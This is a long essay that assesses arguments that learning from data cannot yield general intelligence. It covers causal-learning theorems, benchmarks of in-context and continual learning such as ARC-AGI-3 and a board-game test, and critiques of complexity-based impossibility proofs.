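A model that can only repeat causal facts from its training text is no use where nobody has yet done the experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a learner could learn how to experiment from records, without acting during training (*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, 2023).

The researchers generated small systems of five variables, A to E, with a new pattern of causes each time. An expert program changed each variable in turn, measured the effect on the others, and used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. A transformer learned to imitate the recorded actions. In all the training records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then had the transformer choose its own actions in systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D.

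The network ran its own experiments, found the link and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the expert's far better than they matched rules based on correlations. Follow-up tests showed that it had to intervene in the new system rather than only observe it, as the theorem implies. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered at a time, the network also experimented on the right five when that combination had never come up in training.

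The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these properties, and the test used the third. The model succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

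Explanations also helped with shortcuts. In another experiment, the rewarded object in training always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. When no single object differed in all three, agents that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture chose by texture.

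Lampinen and colleagues distinguish passive data from observational data. Someone who reads a scientific paper learns passively, but the results still come from experiments. The study's learners were also passive, but their records were full of interventions, so the study does not contradict the theorem. It shows that a learner can use recorded interventions to investigate new causes instead of just repeating old ones. However, the systems were tiny, and the researchers expect learners that act during training to do better in general.

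### Learners that act

Reinforcement learning is a more direct reply, because the learner acts and sees what follows. Bareinboim and colleagues place it at the level of intervention, while Pearl told Mackenzie he would put it at "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it cannot infer anything about a third move it has not tried, or about the combined effect of two actions it has only tried separately.

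This explanation underrates programs that learn a model of their environment. EfficientZero V2, which plays Atari games, uses its learned model to predict the results of moves it has not made. Those predictions may be wrong for moves unlike any in its experience, but that is a problem of generalization, not a lack of interventions.

Language models also act now. A coding agent that edits a program and runs it is doing an experiment, and so is an agent exploring an unfamiliar game. But these experiments teach a model mostly about software and little about how patients respond to a drug or how customers respond to a price. For those questions, it still depends on what people have written down.

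### What a robust agent must have learned

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind asked whether an agent needs causal knowledge at all, or whether some other inductive bias could let it handle new situations. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that can handle enough kinds of change must have learned a causal model, whatever its design or training.

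The coins illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose an agent can either take 70 cents or make a bet that pays a dollar if Y is 1. Somebody announces that they will set X to 1 with probability q, and to 0 otherwise. The bet is then worth

first world: 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q dollars

second world: 0.5 dollars

A good agent bets whenever q is above 0.75 in the first world and never bets in the second. By varying q and watching the agent's choices, we can tell which world it has learned to expect, and the value of q at which it starts betting shows how strongly X affects Y.

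Richens and Everitt extend this to any number of variables. An observer who knows an agent's best choices under every mixture of such changes can reconstruct all the causes that affect its score, including links between variables the agent cannot see. The result holds for almost all environments. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links and has a small error that grows in proportion to the agent's losses. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well after any of these changes.

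The proof applies only to agents that cope with changes to every relevant variable, which even people don't do. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying a scan, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to other decisions. Less capable agents may not need to learn as much. *General agents contain world models* shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of each action can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world.

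The theorem supports Pearl's view that robust intelligence requires causal knowledge, but not his view that learning machines cannot acquire it. Richens and Everitt mention a network that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution. The orbits network had no comparable representation of gravity, so learning to predict accurately produces a usable model only in some cases.

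Training cannot produce such a model if the data do not determine it. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that predicts a label from some features. The label might be a disease and the features its symptoms, or the features might be causes of the label. The training data can look the same in both cases, but the right way to adapt to a changed population differs. Without further assumptions or data from the new population, no training method can reliably adapt correctly.

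### Which premise fails

Pearl's argument requires that observations alone do not determine the effects of actions, and that learning machines have only observations to learn from. The first claim is a theorem, and none of the replies refutes it. The second was a reasonable description of most image classifiers in 2018, but it is false of language models and of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

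It remains true of many specialized systems, such as the models that linked asthma to a lower risk from pneumonia. A hospital that trains a network on its own records and uses it to choose treatments is in the same position as the observer with the coins. Such a system's failure is foreseeable in a strong sense, because anyone who knows its data and assumptions can work out which causal questions it has no basis for answering.

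A lack of interventions explains the confusion of correlation with cause. It also explains some shortcuts, since deliberately photographing cows on beaches is an intervention on the background. It explains invented birthdays much less well, because no experiment reveals a stranger's date of birth. The ability to experiment also doesn't guarantee lasting knowledge. A robot with fixed weights could discover that the green toys make a noise and have to discover it again the next day.

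## Learning that stops after training as the cause

Developers usually stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it. Some critics see this as the central fault because they think a system with fixed weights can only reuse what it learned in training. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which introduces a test of how AI agents learn through long practice, argues that new tools and problems keep appearing, so "no static training dataset can ever cover everything in advance". If models could only reuse stored patterns, that would help explain why they fail on new combinations and need so much training data.

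In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account how much a system knew at the start and how much experience it needed. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. Under his definition, a chess program that beats every grandmaster after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after ten.

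*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It also makes the claim about reuse explicit, arguing that language models that have only been pretrained can only memorize patterns in their training data and interpolate between them, so they fail even elementary tasks of a new kind.

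That conclusion does not follow from fixed weights alone. The circuits in a laptop's processor never change either, but installing a program lets the laptop do new things, because what the processor does also depends on what is in memory. Likewise, a language model's output depends on its input as well as its weights.

### Weights, context and notes

A system can keep a lesson in its weights, in its context or in notes. Lessons stored in the weights during training are available in every later conversation. The context is the text the model is currently working with, which can include its own earlier reasoning. Learning in context is fast, and Lake and Baroni's network used it to work out new grammars from 14 examples with its weights frozen. But the context has a maximum length, and the next conversation starts without it. Notes are files that a model writes and later reads back into its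 context. They can last indefinitely, but they contain only what the model wrote down.

Much of this depends on the software around the model. When the context fills up, the software may drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction.

Continual learning means acquiring knowledge and skills throughout use without losing earlier ones. Simply carrying on with training tends to fail at this, for a reason that shows up even in a network with two weights. Suppose that

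output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and that both weights are 1, so that the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. A new example then arrives in which the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the second input is 0, so only w₁ changes. It rises to 3, which makes the new example right, but (1, 1) now gives 4. The weights 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training will find them only if it also repeats the old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Repeating old examples helps, but it takes extra computation and somebody has to keep the examples.

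### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet designed the first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure learning during use. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to colour in every enclosed area. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

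The winner of the first public ARC-AGI-1 contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through huge numbers of small programs assembled from hand-written parts. In 2024 the best contest score reached 53.5%, thanks to test-time training, which updates a model's weights using the examples in each puzzle. This is good evidence that updating the weights during use can help. But OpenAI's o1 and o3 also made striking progress on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024 by writing out long chains of thought, with no change to their weights.

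ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format, but their rules involve several steps, so people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The best entry in that year's contest, from a team at Nvidia, scored 24% with a small model, using test-time training and artificially generated puzzles.

The organizers came to distrust high scores by commercial models on both tests. A company can have a model invent puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, the model may have little left to learn during the test. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC's data files assign those colours to 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only the numbers and did not mention ARC.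 The model's training data evidently included ARC data, intentionally or not.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 uses small video games instead of puzzles. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and other agents. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

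Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers deliberately made these different from the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two finished every level. A typical attempt took about seven minutes.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, including those spent finding out how the game works:

score for a level = (actions by the median person who completed it / actions by the AI)²

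An AI that takes twice as many actions as that person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Levels it doesn't complete score zero, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the total. A model that completed only the first level of every game, using 3.7 times as many actions as people do, would also score about 0.5%, so these models had learned almost nothing beyond the tutorials. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43% and 0.18%.

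People could raise these scores by building a better harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do. A team at Duke University built one that let a model run programs to search its record of past moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The first result suggests that the model could read the screen and use the controls well enough, and the second suggests that the team had supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

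### The same weights with a better memory

OpenAI's engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the private games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, according to the records of play, the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. As the record grew, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

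OpenAI kept the weights the same, retained the model's reasoning, and summarized text instead of dropping it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. People score well below 100% because the standard for each level is the median among those who completed it, and many testers did not finish. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. It also changed the two settings together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

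GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gave a much larger demonstration. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the private games with the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and with one that preserves its reasoning and uses compaction:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
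| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. If anything, this comparison understates Astra's advantage, because the human median excludes people who gave up.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had announced the AGI era based on the 99.9%, when the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, and on it Astra's 62.7% is eight times Sol's 7.8%. But the higher figure is more relevant to whether a system with fixed weights can acquire a skill, because the second harness lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, as human testers can, and contains no advice about the games.

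The table is also evidence against the idea that Astra was just retrieving solutions from training. At low effort, its score rose from 17.5% to 98% when it could remember its own reasoning about the game in progress. A stored solution would be in the weights with or without that memory. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games, which would have taught it general methods for exploring them, but it still had to discover how each private game worked.

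In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" meant moving two coloured mechanisms in order. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards. It added programs for combat and for the guards' patrols as it encountered them, and checked its predictions against what happened.

ARC Prize said that before launch it had expected action efficiency to remain "a dividing line between humans and AI", because a machine might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person. It found that this was still true of brute-force search, but that leading models tended either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

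The organizers do not regard Astra as an AGI. Their games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, and are much simpler than the real world. Counting actions also leaves out expense. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished. By Chollet's standard, a measure of efficiency should also take prior knowledge into account, and Astra had read vastly more than any tester. The result shows that an extensively trained system can learn quickly, much as an experienced gamer picks up a new game.

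### A board game played thirty times

An ARC game takes minutes, but many human skills take weeks of practice. Epoch AI tested longer practice using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. In the segment it used, players can achieve up to 21 objectives, and a playthrough takes an experienced player two to four hours. Epoch gave the models the rules, a card database and a folder for notes, and told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count.

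Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started higher.

In the game, careless play causes fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and got about 15 rounds out of a day. Random play lost 3.5 cards a round and got about five rounds, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got about eight. They also explored little. Players can choose among 32 broad types of deck, and the best may score twice as much as the worst, but models used a single type for at least half their practice games.

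Bad notes were only part of the problem, since the models also had difficulty acting on lessons they already had. When Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with more specific steps helped more.

An outside auditor, Generality Labs, examined the test that month and found that the models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. It also thought the setup might understate the models' ability to learn. Epoch chose not to make the models reorganize their notes, because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure.

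A model that already plays well may score highly without learning anything, so Epoch began comparing a model's score on two playthroughs after eight practice ones with its score on two playthroughs without practice. The difference measures what practice added. Snorkel AI's test of continual learning similarly subtracts the score of an otherwise identical system that keeps no memory between tasks. In one task, the AI plays poker against an opponent with a fixed weakness and has to notice that weakness from the results of earlier hands.

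*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by Epoch AI, reports that the July models did no better after practice, or even did worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. The October models also took better notes.

GPT-6 Astra raised the headline score in a less informative way. In its October update, Epoch AI reported that Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the problem of fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same trick. Earlier models had played the card without identifying how strong it was, so Astra's discovery was an advance in play. But someone reading the card database might notice the trick without any practice. Epoch has since banned the card.

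More recent models have come closer to people. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The human figure comes from an experiment with 13 people, and Epoch calculated it differently, by comparing each person's last two games with their first two. The players knew that the early games didn't count, so this comparison may exaggerate how much they learned, though reviewers who read the records saw nobody treating those games as throwaways.

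### Practice at other work

Another comparison of people and machines was less favourable to the machines. Yingying Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 matches of three competitive games, and tested four "self-evolving" agents, which try to improve by reflecting on their own play. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, recounts that most of the students moved from grabbing immediate gains to planning ahead. In the three games, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 players improved on the measures specific to each game. The agents' improvements were brief and patchy. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents reflected on their games but could not turn those reflections into lasting changes in how they played.

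*EdgeBench* (2026) covers longer and more practical work. Each of its 134 tasks gives an agent at least 12 hours and detailed feedback. Human experts whose effort was recorded spent an average of 57 hours on a task. ByteDance Seed designed the scoring to reflect how an agent learns and improves during a task, but an already skilled agent could presumably also score well.

People also learn as they go when they do research, because each experiment should affect the choice of the next. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from a test called InnovationEval, which suggests that AI cannot yet automate AI research. This evidence alone does not show whether the obstacle is learning from experience or something else.

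### What fixed weights still prevent

The claim that a system with fixed weights can only retrieve stored patterns can no longer be defended, unless "patterns" includes general methods for working out unfamiliar situations. But people reuse such methods too, so the claim would then not distinguish people from machines.

*ARC-AGI-3* makes a narrower version of this argument. It claims that reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covered it well and there is an exact way to check answers, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". This overstates the contrast, since an experienced doctor reasons better about illnesses than about engines. The paper may still be right about how much preparation a model needs before it can start learning a new job, but a short game does not test that.

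Fixed weights prevent a lesson from becoming part of the model. If a user teaches a model the rules of an unusual filing system, the model cannot use those rules in another user's conversation unless software passes on notes from the first. Notes also suit some lessons better than others. A rule about fatigue in a card game fits in a sentence, but somebody who has learned to ride a bicycle cannot write down instructions that would let a beginner stay upright. A robot's motor skills may be similar, so success at text-based games is weak evidence that notes could replace practice for a robot.

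Changing the weights after every conversation would not necessarily be better. The model might forget what it learned earlier, and the failures of latent learning show that a model can often use a fact more flexibly when the fact is in the context than when it is stored in the weights. Epoch AI points out that a company would also find it harder to test a system for dangerous abilities before release if the system could acquire new ones afterwards.

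Fixed weights also could not be the common cause of the other shortfalls, because most of those arise while the weights are still changing. A language model uses its trillions of tokens during training. Marcus's copying network learned to end every number with 0 while it was still being trained. A chatbot that kept learning from its users could correct a false date of birth after someone complained, but it would still have no information about the next unfamiliar person it was asked about.

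## Attempted proofs that learning from data cannot suffice

Some writers think they can prove that learning from data will never produce general intelligence, or would take impossibly long to do so. A valid proof would be the strongest basis for predicting that the approach will fall short, because it would cover systems that nobody has built yet.

The best-known attempt depends on computational intractability. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. If every method needs far more steps than that in the worst cases, the problem is intractable. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, which a laptop can do in an instant. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000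 years. An intractable problem may still be solvable in principle, and many individual cases of it may be easy.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that building a human-like mind from data is intractable in this sense. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, and imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI from examples of what people do. Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour, both written as strings of 0s and 1s.

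Ingenia has great advantages over real engineers. The examples contain no errors or bias, Ingenia can use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and a good enough program that fits in the available memory is sure to exist. The standard is also very low:

P(the program's behaviour is human-like) ≥ h/b + ε(n)

Here b is the number of possible behaviours, h is the number that people might show in the situation, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time is good enough. The learning method may fail to find such a program on most attempts, as long as its chance of finding one is not negligible in the same sense.

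According to the "Ingenia theorem", no tractable method can learn human-like behaviour from data. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations. They add that building a mind one ability at a time would not help, because engineers who could tractably build the parts and assemble them would have solved the same intractable problem.

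### How the proof works

The proof shows by reduction that a method for solving Ingenia's problem would also solve another problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022.

In Hirahara's problem, a source produces strings of n digits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size has an accuracy above

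1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), with δ between 0 and 1

When δ is 0.5 and n is 10,000, the second term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the accuracy is practically that of a coin toss. The task is to say which of the two cases holds. This can be hard because a short program can produce labels that look random to anyone who doesn't know the program, much as a good cipher makes a message look like noise.

The reduction has five steps:

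1. Suppose that some tractable method, M, solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Hirahara's problem. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and let M learn from samples of them.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

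If a perfect program exists, M will sometimes find one that beats chance. Even if it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the probability of at least one success in 50,000 attempts is more than 99%. If no program beats chance, M cannot find one. The whole procedure is tractable if M is, so it would solve a problem that has no tractable solution. Therefore M cannot exist.

### The same proof for photographs

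The reasoning is valid if M has to work on every source of data. Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, whereas step 2 gives M data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn very well from human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's strings. The journal that carried the original proof published this reply in 2026.

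Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on what the situations and behaviours are, so they could be photographs and labels from ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers. If the proof were sound, it would also show that no tractable method can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. By the same steps, no tractable method could learn even to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

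If the source can be anything, the theorem is true but shows only that some rules are unlearnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If the source must be human behaviour, nobody has shown that a learner for it could also solve Hirahara's problem. Guerzhoy compares the error to declaring a particular logic puzzle intractable because its class is intractable in general, even though some puzzles in such classes have a special structure that makes them easy.

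Human behaviour has plenty of structure. For example, a record of people's chess moves contains almost no illegal ones. This structure may or may not make human behaviour learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it does. But Ingenia has to cope with every possible source of data, including sources without such structure. So although Ingenia has cleaner data than any real engineer, its generous conditions do not make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, contrary to what van Rooij and colleagues say.

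### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy sees three barriers to repairing the proof. The first is that nobody has defined "human-like" mathematically, and a proof about human behaviour needs a precise description of which behaviours people show in which situations. Requiring only that a computer can sample the data efficiently also allows endless gibberish that no person would produce.

Someone might instead try to prove that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms by hand, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could work out the rule from the results. But people have little working memory, so they would write down intermediate steps, and a learner that saw those steps might find the task much easier. Leaving the steps out could make the problem artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret, random key, which obviously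 no learner can do. The proof would therefore have to concern a part of behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting.

The last barrier is inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that does well on every problem, but not one whose biases happen to suit human behaviour, as those of convolutional networks suit photographs. In the extreme case, a method could ignore its examples and output a fixed, human-like program. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that such a program exists, so if human behaviour is the only target, this method would solve Ingenia's problem almost instantly. Engineers cannot use the method because nobody has the program, but its existence means that no theorem about a single, fixed source can establish intractability in this sense. A repaired proof would have to cover a family of possible human behaviours and give a reason to think that engineers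 face all of them.

Intractability results of this kind assume that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues from evolution that if producing creatures with human language is intractable, then either that assumption is false or something extraordinarily unlikely happened on Earth.

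Evolution, however, did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so it did not solve Ingenia's problem. Children are a better example, because if thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain is a computer that comes to behave like the people around it within about twenty years. Children may manage this only because of what they start with, but Ingenia can use any method, including one that starts with the same things.

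In a 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest repeat that AI systems are decoys and "cannot scale". They cite the 2024 proof as settled and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They also argue, independently of the proof, that a system may predict what people do but explain nothing about how they think. In a Radboud University press release, Guest notes that people had tables for predicting the tides long before they understood what caused them. This is a good reason for psychologists to be careful, but a system that doesn't explain human thinking can still be intelligent.

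Even a sound theorem about human-likeness would not settle whether learning from data can produce general intelligence. A program that multiplied perfectly would be unlike people, who make mistakes. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that rigorous tests will always reveal differences between AI systems and people. They are probably right, but some of those differences will exist because the AI system performs better.

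### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue for the stronger conclusion that no amount of computing power would be enough. They argue that computers run models and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a mind. They contrast "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, with complex systems, which evolve, depend on context and have no stable set of possible states. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex.

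One objection is that the brain is a physical object, and many physicists think a computer could in principle simulate any finite physical object. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the governing equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly interacts. That is a convincing reply to anyone who plans to copy a particular brain particle by particle, but AI developers do not work that way.

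William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, made a similar criticism of the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first set out their case. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their argument as requiring that software emulating the human brain is the only route to human-level intelligence. He replies that an AI only has to do what the brain does, and only about as well. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars that are as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are far less reliable than that, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough.

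Rapaport also finds a gap in the mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no known type of model can capture complex systems, but this does not exclude types that nobody has invented. They also come close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model predictively, in which case calling the brain complex assumes what they have to prove. A textbook they rely on describes complex systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

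The 2026 essay does not close this gap. It gives the opinion that people will not be able to create the necessary mathematics, even with the help of automatic optimization, but does not prove it. It also holds that the mind is entirely physical and that the brain responds well to new situations "without any preparation". If so, at least one physical system has this ability, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model.

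Much of the essay is about whether test scores are evidence of general ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions, probably because they were in the training data. The second finding suggests scores were too high, but some of the flawed problems rejected correct answers, which would have made scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not show that an ability is missing.

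Landgrebe and Smith do make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail if testers keep renewing their material, keep it out of training and prevent developers from optimizing for it, because they argue that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". The private games of ARC-AGI-3 met some of these conditions, and GPT-6 Astra completed them with fewer actions than most people. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that games with fixed rules are logic systems. The prediction would then apply only to open-ended work such as negotiation, where there is much less evidence.

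### Syllogisms without certainty

*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, by Tiansi Dong and colleagues, is about a far smaller task, syllogistic reasoning. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises about three classes. For example, if some lawyers are presidents and no presidents are scientists, then some lawyers are not scientists. Of the 256 forms of syllogism, 24 are valid. In the paper's terms, a system reasons at the symbolic level if it can recognize every valid syllogism and construct a counterexample to every invalid one, even on inputs unlike its training data.

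Dong and colleagues argue that language models can't reach this level because of how they assign probabilities. From "all A are B" and "all B are C", it follows that all A are C and, if classes are not empty, as Aristotle assumed, that some A are C. A model's probabilities for the next word must add up to one, so it cannot assign 100% to both "all" and "some". The arithmetic is right, but the probability of a word does not measure whether a conclusion is valid. A model that writes "all" half the time and "some" the other half always gives a valid conclusion. If a user asks about each conclusion separately, the model can assign a probability near 100% to "valid" both times.

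Their other argument is that training a network to go straight from premises to conclusions gives it conflicting goals. To recognize objects, it should fill in parts it cannot see, but to reason logically, it must add nothing to the premises. Their example is Euler Net, an image network that receives each premise as a picture of two circles. When each picture contained only one circle, the network sometimes drew a conclusion about the missing circles as if they were there.

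Dong and colleagues trained it to reject such pictures, then tested it on half circles, which it sometimes treated as whole circles and sometimes ignored. They conclude that every new category of bad input creates new borderline cases, so no training set can cover them all. This is true, but it is a problem of vision more than of logic, because somebody would also have to decide how much of a circle counts as a circle before a hand-written logic program could use the same pictures.

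The paper also reports experiments in which Euler Net scored 99.8% on its usual test but 56% on randomly generated circles. After 19 rounds of training on its own mistakes, it reached 97.8%. On a new set of problems covering all 24 valid types, it scored 76% overall and 100% on 8 of the types.

GPT-5, a much more capable system, judged all 256 forms with four kinds of names for the classes, and got between 98% and 100% of the decisions right, depending on the names. When the names were long random strings, every decision was correct but 25 of the explanations were wrong. Dong and colleagues argue that training ends when accuracy reaches 100%, so a system could never go on to correct its explanations. But the usual loss keeps falling after every answer is right, because the network can still become more confident. Developers can also score the explanations themselves. The best rate of correct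 decisions with correct explanations rose from 46.9% for GPT-3.5 to 82.4% for GPT-4o and 93.4% for GPT-5, which gives no sign of a barrier.

These results do show that correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning. Dong and colleagues offer an alternative, Sphere Neural Networks, which guarantees correct reasoning for syllogisms and needs no training data. The networks represent classes as spheres and search for an arrangement that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If there is none, the syllogism is valid.

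### Proofs that a computer can check

The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test of reasoning than syllogisms. In June, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about the theory of computation, discussed an AI disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The blog called this impressive but noted that for every such success there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. It also described "a huge chasm" between Erdős's conjectures and the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Within six months, AI had helped to solve two of these, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. The blogger also doubted they would live to see anyone settle whether P equals NP, which remains open.

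Complexity theory had seemed to give a reason to expect less of AI in mathematics. Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* sets out an argument that starts from the general problem of deciding whether an arbitrary statement follows from given axioms, which is extremely hard for many mathematical theories. Its conclusion is that no advance in computing, including AI, will radically change how hard it is to settle important open questions.

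The general problem is as hard as ever, but mathematicians only need proofs of particular statements, which may have structure that a person or a machine can exploit. Guerzhoy criticizes the Ingenia proof for the same inference from the general case to the particular one, and events in mathematics have shown that this inference can mislead.

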